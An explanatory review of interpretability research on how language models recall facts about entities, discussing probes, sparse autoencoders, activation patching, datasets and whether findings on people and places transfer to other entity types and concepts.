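# Do findings about how language models recall facts on people and places hold for other kinds of entity?

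## What studies of factual recall measure, and how entities differ

In factual recall, a language model produces a fact it learned in training, without a document to read from. For example, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Interpretability researchers look inside the model to learn how it recognises a name, where the fact about that name enters the computation, and what goes differently when the model makes a fact up. They call the subject of a factual question an entity. Most entities in their experiments are well-known people, places and creative works, but people also ask language models about many other things, such as small villages, characters in novels, species of beetle, legal concepts and products that do not exist. Whether the findings apply to these depends partly on what a study measured and partly on how these entities differ from the ones studied.

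### One question inside a transformer

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sentences such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" The fact that answers this question consists of a subject (LeBron James), a relation (date of birth) and an attribute (30 December 1984). The entity is the subject, and many other facts about it have different relations, such as height, birthplace and team.

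A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Frequent words tend to get a token of their own. Names often do not: the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

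vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and position is called an activation, and all the tools described below read or change activations.

Attention lets each position in the text draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activation at "LeBron" therefore cannot depend on "James", and "James" is the first position at which the whole name is available. This is why Geva and colleagues read the model's representation of a subject at the last token of its name, and why Ferrando and colleagues look for signs of recognition there. The activation at "James" can also depend on words before the name, such as "the player", but not on later words, such as "born". This complicates comparisons between athletes and cities, because the words before the name change along with the name.

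The model predicts the next token at every position, but the reply starts from the prediction at the last one, the answer position. In a chat model, a few fixed markers after the question close the user's message, and the answer position is the last of these markers. A final step converts the top layer's activation there into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Many experiments score only the first token, so they use unfinished sentences that the attribute would continue, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Geva and colleagues treat the predicted token as the attribute even when it is only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

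A researcher can measure familiarity, or whether the model has learned anything about an entity, at the last token of its name. The activation at the answer position can also reflect the relation, and a researcher can try to predict from it whether the answer will be right. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) observes that a model may recognise an entity through one fact and fail on another, so the study asks one open-ended question per entity. Ferrando and colleagues ask for specific attributes. They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two right and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess can cause an entity to be misclassified. Other studies set different thresholds, so the meaning of "known" varies slightly between papers.

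### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build a probe for familiarity, they might collect the activations at the last token of a few hundred athletes' names, label each name as known or unknown based on the model's own answers, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for known names and low for unknown ones, where h is the activation. If the probe then sorts names that were not in its training set, the activations contain information about familiarity. But the model may not use that information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the label, or later layers may not use what the probe reads. One safeguard the survey describes is to train the same probe on random labels and see how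 much worse it does.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that finds directions in a model's activation space without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec a + b_dec. Training favours an accurate reconstruction that uses few non-zero numbers. Each entry in the list corresponds to one direction in activation space, called a feature (or "latent" in many papers). Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives the example of a Paris feature, which may be relevant whether a prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A recognition feature is active mainly on known entities, or mainly on unknown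 ones.

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and observe the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. A full experiment repeats this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

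Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. An activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights, a sparse autoencoder feature, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. A researcher might add the direction of an "unknown entity" feature at the token "James" and see whether the model declines to give a birth date that it would otherwise supply. The control is a random direction of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model's output.

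AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common score for detectors. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Suppose a familiarity probe gives three known athletes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown athletes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The known athlete scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a known athlete with an unknown one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same for a set of cities whose scores were each 0.3 higher. But a cut-off of 0.55, which rejects all three unknown athletes, would accept two of the three unknown cities.

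### Type, fame, existence and concreteness

An entity's type is the category it belongs to: athlete, city, song, species. Its fame is how often training text mentions it. Existence separates real entities from fictional ones, which come from a published story or myth, and from invented ones, whose names researchers made up and about which there is nothing to know. Concreteness separates particular things, such as a person or a bridge, from abstractions. (A species or a common noun such as "hammer" falls somewhere in the middle.)

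| Entity | Type | Fame | Existence | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lewandowski | athlete | high | real | concrete |
| an obscure village | place | low | real | concrete |
| Sherlock Holmes | person (a detective) | high | fictional | concrete, within the stories |
| an invented athlete | athlete | none | invented | presented as concrete |
| "justice" | concept | high, as a word | no clear answer | abstract |

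Lewandowski and the village differ in both type and fame. If a detector works on famous footballers and fails on small villages, that result alone doesn't show whether the problem is places or obscurity. A lower-division footballer would be a cleaner comparison with Lewandowski, since only fame changes. With a footballer made up for a test, fame and existence both change, whatever the name, because a made-up footballer has no fame. Famous fictional characters help separate the two. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exist but appears often in training text, so a signal that marks him as known is probably tracking familiarity, and a signal that groups him with invented athletes may be tracking existence.

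An entity's type label also does not show whether the entity exists. In the widely used OntoNotes scheme, which *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) adapts, the label PERSON covers fictional people too. Invented names can belong to any type. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up answers, contains nonexistent animals, plants, medicines, businesses, events and products. A study that separates type from existence has to include both real and invented names within each type. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, does this by using known, real but unknown, and fabricated names for each of its types, which are athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

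A concept such as justice is harder to describe with a fixed set of attributes. It has no birth date, as a person does, or mayor, as a city does, and the question "What is justice?" can't be answered with a single attribute. A study that moves from athletes to concepts must therefore change the relations it tests and the sentences it uses, as well as the entities. The last token of the name may also play a different role. In a long name, it is where the model combines information from several tokens, whereas a common word such as "justice" may be a single token, with nothing to combine.

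### Three claims in "the finding generalises"

When researchers report that a mechanism found with athletes generalises to cities, they may mean that the same internal component is involved. For example, the same feature may be active on unknown cities as on unknown athletes, or the same attention head may carry the attribute to the answer position. They may mean that a detector trained on athletes works on cities without retraining, which they establish with a transfer test. Or they may mean that an intervention has the same effect on behaviour, for instance that steering with one direction makes the model decline questions about both.

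Whether two types of entity use "the same component" depends on what counts as the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) discusses this problem for comparisons between different models, where two components might count as the same because they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, or interact with other components in the same way. Within a single model, researchers can at least check whether one particular feature or head is active for both types of entity. But Trott's distinction still applies, because a feature might be active on both unknown athletes and unknown cities yet influence later layers in only one of the two cases.

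A direction that detects a property in new prompts can still fail to change the model's output when used for steering. Walsh and Barkett (2026) give an example from outside factual recall in *Representation Without Control*. They found a direction that separated prompts about settled gains and losses from prompts about open ones, including held-out prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's bets. Similarly, a probe trained on athletes might perfectly separate cities the model knows from those it doesn't, while adding the probe's direction to the activations might not change its answers about them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a related distinction between sparse autoencoder features that are more sensitive to the input and those that affect the output. Researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses the information a probe detects, as *Decodability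 is Not Causality* (2026) argues for probes of truthfulness.

An intervention can also have the same effect on two types of entity when different components normally produce the behaviour for each type. Steering a chat model strongly along an "unknown entity" direction might make it decline questions about both players and villages, even if its refusals about villages normally arise through a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work through such unintended pathways.

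A detector for whether a model recognizes an entity may fail on a new type of entity even if the model uses the same component for both types. For example, one feature may be active on unknown athletes and unknown villages, but more weakly on the villages, so that a cut-off chosen on athletes misses them. A detector may also transfer when no recognition component is involved. A probe trained on athletes may work on cities because it responds to how common the tokens in a name are, a property that famous names of both types could share.

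### What is at stake for hallucination detectors

One way to catch hallucinations, which are answers a model makes up, is to run a detector on the model's activations. Training the detector requires many reliably labelled examples, which are easier to get for entities with a list of checkable facts. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, take their entities from Wikidata, a public database that records attributes for each entry, so that a program can mark the model's answers. Users may also ask about entities that have no such list. The benchmark *WildHallucinations* (2024) starts from entities that real users ask about, which span many subject areas.

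A monitor that only raises a flag needs just the detector to transfer to other entity types. A developer who wants the model to decline when it lacks the relevant knowledge also needs the intervention to transfer. Evidence about components is less directly useful, but it can help predict which untested types will cause problems.

The detector's errors would depend on what it learned from its training names. If it responds to fame, it will flag a correct answer about an obscure village. If it responds to odd-looking names, it may catch "Penapis lusitanica", a nonexistent animal in HalluLens, but it will also flag real species with Latin names and miss Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player with an ordinary-looking name in the experiments of Ferrando and colleagues. A detector of unfamiliar names should let through the answer that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, which is right within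 the stories, but it would let through a wrong answer about him just as readily because his name is familiar.

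## Which entities have been tested

To study recall, researchers need hundreds or thousands of facts that a program can check. Some take these facts from a public database, and some have a language model write them. Others study how a model represents names rather than facts, so they only need text with the names already marked. Each source covers some kinds of entity and leaves out others.

### Six test sets

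Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced CounterFact, a dataset for testing whether a researcher can change one fact in a model's weights without disturbing others. Each record consists of a subject, a relation, the true attribute and a false one to replace it. For example, the subject could be the Space Needle, the relation its city, the true attribute Seattle and the false one Paris. The subjects are real entities. CounterFact has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects, with an average of 645 records per relation, which implies about 34 relations. It has only 749 distinct attributes, so many subjects share one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which reuses the first 2,000 records to study a non-transformer network, lists CounterFact's sources as Wikidata and ParaRel, a collection of facts with several phrasings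 for each relation.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, also started from ParaRel. They wanted to control whether a model recalls a fact or repeats a conflicting claim from its prompt, so they wrote false claims about real entities. One false claim was that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. They sampled 150 entities for each of 27 relations, or at most 4,050 entities, and got 7,642 data points. They deliberately included obscure entities, dividing the sample into a high and a low tier by Wikipedia page views. Elkhorn Ridge had 1,536 views.

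In 2023, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied one relation for one entity type, the sport an athlete plays. Their dataset has 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata. They chose this task because it has many examples of each answer, and because one part of an athlete's name usually isn't enough to tell the sport, so the model has to combine the parts. They conjectured that models recall other classes of fact in a similar way, but did not focus on this.

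*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses facts written by the language model Claude. They cover 42 relations and 4,610 entities: 1,662 buildings, 1,312 companies, 866 people, 442 films and 328 programming languages. The prompt called for "Well-known entities first; real entities only" and instructed Claude to skip an entity if it had any doubt about even one attribute.

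Two studies took names from running text. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined whether a model's activations group together different names for the same entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", and separate entities that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. They used ZELDA-TRAIN, a dataset for telling such entities apart, and dropped entities with fewer than five mentions to get a reliable average activation for each entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out a whole name from the activation at its last token. Their names come from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous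 names, but they ignored these labels. The main experiments in both studies concern names, so they provide more evidence about how models represent entities than about how models retrieve attributes.

| Study | Year | Entity types | Number of entities | Obscure, fictional or invented entities | Results by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 2022 | Mixed, including people, landmarks, companies and products | 20,391 | No separate groups | No, apart from single cases |
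| Google DeepMind | 2023 | Athletes in three sports | 1,500 | No, only athletes the model knows | Only one type |
| Sakata and colleagues | 2025 | Mixed, including politicians, sports teams and places | All in ZELDA-TRAIN with at least five mentions | Rarest entities removed, no separate groups | No, by ambiguity and variety of names |
| Morand and colleagues | 2025 | People, organisations, locations, miscellaneous | All names in CoNLL-2003 | Rare names included, random token sequences as a control | No, by length and frequency of names |
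| Farahani and colleagues | 2026 | Mixed, with 27 relations | At most 4,050 | Obscure entities included | No, by model, benchmark and place of intervention |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 2026 | Buildings, companies, people, films, programming languages | 4,610 | Fictional entities excluded, well-known ones preferred | Yes |

### How the selection arises

Researchers who take their facts from Wikidata can only test models on what it records. A small-town family bakery has an owner and a founding year, but it probably doesn't have a Wikidata entry, so it can't become a test item. Wikidata does cover more than famous people and places, with entries for Sherlock Holmes, aspirin, the French Revolution and many obscure villages. Whether these end up in a dataset depends on which relations the researchers pick and what other requirements they set.

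Facts with one short answer are the easiest to score. Bo Jackson played both baseball and American football professionally. If a model gives each sport a probability of 45%, neither reaches the 50% that the team at Google DeepMind required for the correct sport, so Jackson is excluded even though the two correct answers total 90%. Aspirin would cause a similar problem in a test about what drugs treat. It treats pain, fever and inflammation, and a program that accepts only "pain" would mark the other two answers wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues discard an entity if any of its attributes has the value "varies".

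A sentence pattern also has to work for every subject of a relation. In the same corpus, each relation has five patterns, such as a name followed by "was born in the" and a century, and each run of the experiment uses one of them for all entities. Photosynthesis has no birthplace, architect, headquarters or director, so none of these patterns suits it. A pattern can also fit poorly when the entity does have the relation. Farahani and colleagues' instructions for generating prompts about where something formed include a sentence about the subject forming in 1883 and its first train leaving that year, which suits a railway company but not a rock band.

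Researchers studying how a model retrieves facts often need facts that it can retrieve. For their experiments on where recall happens, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continue prompts from CounterFact. They kept only continuations that named the correct attribute before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of these. If the model wrongly placed Elkhorn Ridge in North America, this rule would exclude the ridge. Similarly, the team at Google DeepMind started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500.

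This last requirement favours famous entities, but it also lets in lucky guesses. The Google DeepMind team pointed out that if a model picked one of three sports at random for 1,000 athletes it had no information about, about 333 of its answers would be right. They set the 50% threshold to reduce this problem. Meng and colleagues used no such threshold, and the correct token had an average probability of only 27% in their sample, so their sample may contain more guesses.

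The editing tests use a less selective set of facts than the 1,000 prompts, although both come from CounterFact. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false attribute a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the 7,500 records in the main test, in many cases presumably because it had never learned the fact.

Ravfogel and colleagues set a stricter requirement than any of these, because one doubtful attribute removes an entity from the whole corpus. For people, the prompt asks for ten attributes besides the name. These include the names of the father, mother and main spouse, none of which is among the seven relations for people in the final corpus. Isaac Newton never married, so he may have failed on the spouse despite his fame. People with less complete records are much more likely to fail. If Claude were sure of each attribute with probability p, independently of the others, a person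 would pass with probability p¹⁰, which is 90% for p = 0.99, 35% for p = 0.9 and 0.1% for p = 0.5.

Some experiments also restrict names by how the tokenizer splits them. When Farahani and colleagues traced attention and MLP outputs inside the model, they used only single-token subjects and attributes. This would allow France but exclude Mandelbrot, which is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t" in an example from Morand and colleagues. Since frequent words tend to be single tokens, this restriction also favours well-known names.

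### Differences between types

Among these six studies, Ravfogel and colleagues give the fullest breakdown by entity type. They tested five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each type and relation, they trained a probe on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest. The probe predicts the first token of the attribute from the activation at the last token of the entity's name. It ranks every token in the vocabulary and scores 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

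They also trained a small one-layer model from scratch on sentences made from the corpus, until it reproduced 99.4% of the facts in a test sample. For this model, the table shows how often a probe on the name's input embeddings ranked the right token first. The figures for the five open models are averages.

| Type | Entities | Relations | Mean reciprocal rank before the first layer | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Small model: right token ranked first |
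|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 56% |

The probes found attributes for all five types far more often than chance, which suggests that this way of encoding facts isn't limited to people. But they did best on people and worst on films. This may be partly because the open models know less about films. Claude confirmed the facts, and an open model with half a billion parameters may never have learned who produced a given film. This is less likely to be the full explanation, though, because the probes showed the same pattern on the small model, which had memorised at least 96.9% of the facts of each type.

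Scores may also differ between types because the relations differ. For people they include gender, which has few possible values, whereas for films they include the screenwriter and the running time. Even within one type, scores varied a lot by relation. In Qwen3-14B, one of the open models, gender and country of birth were among the easier attributes of people, and religion and occupation were among the harder. The number of training examples matters less than one might expect, since programming languages had the fewest entities but came second in the small model. Separating the effect of type from that of relation would require relations that apply to several types, such as the year a company, building or film first existed.

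The best layer also varied by type. For buildings, it was the last layer tested in all five open models, while for programming languages it was between a quarter and halfway through the model in four of the five. The scores for people change little across the upper layers, so the exact position of a peak is not very informative. Still, a detector that always reads the same layer may suit one type better than another. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational.

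Meng and colleagues intervened on activations, but they report averages over all types of entity. In their version of activation patching, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored one activation at a time. On average, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name had a strong effect. The effect was also strong in the individual cases they show for three people, a company and a brand.

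Meng and colleagues also found exceptions. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the last word, "Electric", did not matter. Some product and company names probably behave differently from people's names because one word can already identify the maker. The Google DeepMind team chose athletes because one word of an athlete's name usually isn't enough to identify the person. But Meng and colleagues also found an exception among people. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" seemed to matter most. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such exceptions are for each type of entity.

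Differences in scores between entity types can also come from the entities' names. Sakata and colleagues found that models did worse on entities with several names that look very different from one another, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Models may therefore score worse on sports teams that take a sponsor's name than on cities, even if they know just as much about the teams.

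The frequency of a name matters too. Morand and colleagues found that the best models could write out up to 65% of names exactly from a single activation, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. Success depended more on how often a name appeared in a large collection of training text than on its number of tokens. Fame can also vary greatly between relations. In the sample used by Farahani and colleagues, the median subject had 3,742 page views for questions about continents and 421,244 for questions about manufacturers. Comparing places with products in this sample would therefore also mean comparing obscure entities with famous ones.

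### Common and rare types

The relations sampled by Farahani and colleagues give a rough idea of which entity types are common. Eleven of the 27 relations are about people, including birthplace, native language and musical instrument, and they make up 41% of the data points. Four relations mostly about places (continent, country, province and capital) make up 15%, and four mostly about creative works (original language, language of writing, broadcaster and country of origin) make up another 15%. A further 18% are mostly about companies, other organisations and products, and cover owners, headquarters, manufacturers, developers and places of formation. The remaining relations mix several types. CounterFact probably has a similar make-up because it draws on the same collection. Ferrando and colleagues tested only people, places and creative works, namely players, cities, films and songs.

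The corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues is less centred on people, who make up only 19% of its entities. It has more companies than people, and it includes programming languages, a kind of product that few would think of as a famous name. Across the six sets, organisations and products are less common than people, but there are still a fair number of them. CoNLL-2003 also has a label for organisations. Morand and colleagues ignored the labels, but anyone could use them to repeat the analysis separately for each type.

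Events, species, drugs and laws are much rarer in the six studies, and none of the main results is reported separately for any of these four types. The 42 relations used by Ravfogel and colleagues concern other types. Some events may be present, because Farahani and colleagues have a sentence pattern for things that "took place in" a location, and the miscellaneous names in CoNLL-2003 include sporting events. HalluLens includes invented names for some of these types, but it tests a model's answers rather than its activations. Studies outside these six may have examined a model's internals while it recalls a fact about a drug or a law. Common nouns and abstract concepts are also nearly absent from the six datasets, but other datasets, including one that the Mamba study used alongside CounterFact, cover some of them.

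Test sets for some of the rare types would not be hard to build. Wikidata records the biological family of many species, a species has only one family in a given classification, and one sentence pattern would work for all of them. The genus would be a poor choice because it is the first word of the Latin name. Keeping only species whose family the model already gives correctly would remove most beetles, but probably not the tiger or the common oak. A test set for laws could use the country and year of enactment in much the same way.

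## Interventions on recall, from named things to common nouns and concepts

The standard account of how a language model recalls a fact comes from experiments on named entities by Meng and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues. Researchers have since run similar experiments on verbs, fruits, occupations and classes such as "publisher", and parts of the account seem to hold for these too. But few of the experiments use subjects as abstract as "justice". When results differ between kinds of subject, the relation or the set of possible answers usually differs as well.

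### The recall pathway

Take "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The proposed pathway has three steps:

1. The model gathers the name at its last token. Attention moves information from "Beats" to "Music", and the MLPs of the early and middle layers add information about the company to the activation there, including attributes that the sentence doesn't ask for. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
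2. Attention carries information about the relation, from words such as "owned", to the answer position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the answer position read the enriched activation at "Music" and extract the attribute, "Apple".

The evidence for enrichment comes partly from the experiments in which Meng and colleagues added noise to a name and then restored single activations. Let P be the probability of the right token in a normal run, P\* its probability with the noise, and P\*(h) its probability when the noise stays but the researcher restores activation h. Then:

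total effect of the noise = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

If the noise lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.6 to 0.1, the total effect is 0.5. If restoring one activation at "Music" then raises the probability to 0.4, that activation has an indirect effect of 0.3. Meng and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over many facts for each layer and position, and they attributed the strong effect at the last token of the name mainly to the MLPs.

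Geva and colleagues instead blocked the answer position from attending to particular words in particular layers and measured how much the probability of the attribute fell. Information about the relation reached the answer position in earlier layers than information about the subject did.

Meng and colleagues averaged over CounterFact's mix of people, places, companies, products and other entities, and Geva and colleagues also took their prompts from that dataset. An average over such a mix can hide a type that works differently. If 5% of the prompts were about products, and restoring the activation had no effect for them but an indirect effect of 0.30 for everything else, the overall average would be 0.285. The plot would look almost the same as if products behaved like the rest. Averaging can also obscure where an effect occurs. If the effect peaked in layer 10 for people and layer 25 for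 companies, the average might show a broad plateau that matches neither type.

The three steps are also a simplification. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) summarise later work in which several mechanisms add up to produce the attribute, with contributions from the subject, the relation and the answer position.

### Patching verbs, adjectives and chemical elements

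Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order of these steps on a wider range of subjects. Two of the eight prompt patterns cover countries (capital and official language), and the other six cover past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. Agarwal calls all the subjects entities, including the verbs and adjectives.

The main experiment copies the activation at the answer position from one prompt into another. To find the layer at which the relation starts to determine the answer, Agarwal copies from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and checks whether the model answers "French". For the entity, Agarwal copies from "The capital of Japan is" into the same prompt and checks whether the answer becomes "Tokyo". The starting layer is the first of two consecutive tested layers where the copy succeeds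 more than 40% of the time.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes control | Entity takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The relation came first in all four models, and this held when Agarwal varied the threshold between 20% and 50%. To test whether the copied activation simply contains the word "French", Agarwal copied from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layer where the relation's influence peaked, the models answered "French" in 79% to 86% of such cases and gave the source prompt's answer, here "Japanese", in at most 11%. The activation therefore seems to carry the request for a language, which the model then applies to France. When the activation was copied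 in late layers, "Japanese" was the more common answer.

Information about the entity is present in much earlier layers, but at the entity's own position. When Agarwal copied the activation at "Japan" into the position of "France", the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, while copying at the answer position changed it in about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed. Steering results were similar, in that directions for a relation worked well in the middle layers, while directions for an entity worked much better in late layers than in middle ones.

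These results fit the pathway that Geva and colleagues describe, and most of the prompts are about common words rather than named entities. However, Agarwal reports averages over the eight patterns. The entity curves give each pattern equal weight, so they would reach 40% if four patterns succeeded 80% of the time and the other four never did. In principle, countries and verbs alone could produce the reported onset layers. Opposites, the pattern closest to abstract meaning, make up only 12 of the 171 prompts, so a complete failure on them would barely change an average over all the prompts.

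A dataset by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, would make it easier to compare types. It has five:

| Type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verbs | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical objects | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
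| Occupations | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one attribute without changing the others. Suppose a method identifies part of an activation as encoding a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and sets this part to the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" after the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should, the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two. A method that always changes the continent but also changes the language half the time would score 0.75.

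The average over attributes gives a score for each entity type, but comparing these scores would not isolate the effect of type, because no attribute in RAVEL belongs to two types. The closest match is between a laureate's gender and an occupation's gender bias. If a method did worse on objects than on cities, the reason might be that colour is harder to isolate than country. Some later work drops the common words. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses only RAVEL's cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes for each type.

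### Linear relation decoding

If enrichment has already put the attribute into the activation at the name's last token, a simple operation might be enough to read it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations. Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and o the top layer's activation at the answer position. They approximate everything the model does between the two with

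o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. Each relation has its own W and b, so there is one pair for "plays the instrument" and another for "has the capital".

They derive W and b from the model itself rather than training them. For each of eight example subjects, they calculate the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how each number in o would respond to a small change in each number in s. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of o − Js. These small-change estimates understate how much o changes between real subjects, which makes the slope too shallow. The constant β corrects for this and is 2.25 for GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model in their main experiments.

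The formula's faithfulness is how often its top token matches the model's on new subjects. For Miles Davis and the relation "plays the instrument", both should give "trumpet". To measure what they call causality, Hernandez and colleagues invert the formula to calculate how s would have to change for the output to become "guitar". They then make that change inside the model and check whether the model now outputs "guitar" for Miles Davis.

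They test only facts that the model gets right. Averaging their scores for the individual relations in GPT-J gives the following figures (for bias, they cover six of the seven relations):

| Category | Example | Relations | Facts GPT-J gets right | Mean faithfulness | Mean causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The capital of a country | 26 | 4,652 of 9,696 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Commonsense | The colour of a fruit | 8 | 219 of 374 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
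| Linguistic | The past tense of a verb | 6 | 507 of 806 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Bias | The gender associated with an occupation | 7 | 96 of 213 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

So linear decoding isn't specific to named entities, and on average it worked better for common words. Enrichment also seems to matter for common words, since the formula did worse in all four categories when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's embedding, before the early layers had added anything.

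But the categories differ in more than their subjects. Several bias relations have only two possible answers, so even guessing scores well. Scores also vary widely within a category. Among the factual relations, faithfulness ranges from 0.06 for a company's chief executive to 0.92 for a country's largest city. GPT-J names many chief executives correctly, so it must get from the company to the person in some way that the formula doesn't capture. The causality scores are probably somewhat too high, because Hernandez and colleagues chose, for each relation, the layer that maximised them.

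The wording of a prompt may also matter. Hernandez and colleagues rephrased the prompts for four relations and saw little change. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested linearity on four datasets with a method that avoids the Jacobian. They found that linearity varied between models and layers, and that rephrasing affected it to different degrees.

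### Editing commonsense statements and concepts

Another way to test the pathway is to change the model's weights where it supposedly stores a fact. ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, alters an MLP in one layer so that a subject's name retrieves a new attribute. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts.

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied MEMIT to statements such as "Soil absorbs oil". They had two versions of GPT-2 judge whether whole statements were true or false, because a fill-in test would not work well for prompts such as "People eat", which has many good continuations, including rice, meat and bread. The larger version, GPT-2 XL, initially got 51% or 52% right on their two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, and patching showed no clear pattern. After they fine-tuned it on the task, it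 got 77% and 74% right, and patching showed clear patterns.

On PEP3k, the indirect effect peaked at layer 5 of 48 for the last token of the subject or the verb, and at layer 12 for the object. For named entities, Meng and colleagues had found the peak in the middle layers. The best token to edit differed between the two datasets. When Gupta and colleagues edited at the verb, F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that is lowered by both missed positives and false positives) rose from 76 to 92 on new statements from PEP3k, compared with 85 at the subject and 87 at the object. On 20Q, it rose from 76 to 88 at the object, compared with 86 at the subject and 79 at the verb.

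Gupta and colleagues tested common nouns instead of names, but they also fine-tuned the model and asked for a true-or-false judgement instead of an attribute. Their results therefore don't establish that common nouns use earlier layers than names, or that the subject matters less for them. In a true-or-false test, the object is already in the prompt, and the model has to judge how well all the parts fit together. Early layers and verbs might also matter in a true-or-false test on named entities.

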